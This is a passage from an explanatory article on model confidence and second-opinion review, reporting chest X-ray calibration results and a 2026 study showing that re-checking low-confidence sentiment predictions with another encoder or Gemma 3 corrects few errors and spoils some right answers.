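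On the chest X-rays, OmniMed-Jev cut the AURC from the text model's 0.247 to 0.013, but much of that gap may come from how the text model's answers were reconstructed. A ranking that does better than chance has an AURC below the overall error rate, so the reconstructed answers were probably wrong more than a quarter of the time. The findings the text model actually wrote had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms) of 0.545, close to OmniMed-Jev's 0.562. On the counting task, the reconstruction never picked the right number in 126 cases, which Tang and Chen treat as a failure of the reconstruction. They also tested both models only on images from the same sources as the training data, so the low ECE may not hold at another hospital.

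### Finding an error is not the same as correcting it

So far, a second reading has corrected every error it reached. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the second reader is another model. The task was to judge whether a news article is positive, neutral or negative about a given person or organisation. The first reader was an encoder, a small language model trained to classify text. Its confidence was calculated from 30 predictions per article, with ten dropout runs on each of three trained copies.

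They took the least confident 10% of predictions in four news collections. The last column follows from their error rates.

| Collection | Errors overall | Errors in the least confident 10% | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AspectBench, Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 13.2% | 42.2% | 32% |
| AspectBench, Slovenian | 7.6% | 33.6% | 44% |
| SentiCoref, Slovenian | 20.1% | 41.7% | 21% |
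| NewsMTSC, English | 16.5% | 45.2% | 27% |

Checking articles by confidence found errors at two to four times the rate of random checking, but still missed most of them. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a score can improve on random checking without being calibrated. Using nine predictions per article caught almost as many errors as using 30, so the ranking does not need all 30.

Correcting the errors was much harder. Of the 216 predictions in the SentiCoref group, 90 were wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues gave all 216 to a second encoder or to Gemma 3, a general language model with 27 billion parameters. They measured the effect on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

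| Second opinion | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second encoder replaces the first | 24 | 59 | −3.30 |
| Average of the two encoders | 20 | 42 | −2.52 |
| Gemma, target's name hidden | 8 | 17 | +0.09 |
| Gemma, target's name shown | 11 | 9 | +0.90 |
| Perfect correction | 90 | 0 | +9.14 |

The best option achieved about a tenth of the possible gain, and its 95% interval, from −0.28 to 2.31, includes zero. The second encoder corrected the most errors but turned more than twice as many right answers into wrong ones. A second encoder did help on NewsMTSC, where averaging two encoders raised macro-F1 by 1.51 points, compared with 1.28 for Gemma.

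The balance is worse for high-confidence errors because they are rarer. Let e be the error rate among the predictions under review, s the share of errors that the second reader corrects and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The review increases the number of right answers only if

e × s > (1 − e) × h

On SentiCoref, Gemma with the name shown corrected 11 of 90 errors (s = 0.12) and spoiled 9 of 126 right answers (h = 0.07), so it helps only where more than 37% of the predictions are wrong. The least confident tenth met that condition. In the earlier example of 10,000 predictions, threshold-first ranking selects 2,000, of which only 7.5% are wrong. If s and h stayed the same, Gemma would correct about 18 of the 150 errors and spoil about 132 right answers. It might behave differently on confident predictions, but if it still corrected only 12% of the errors, it would have to spoil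 fewer than 1% of the right answers to help.
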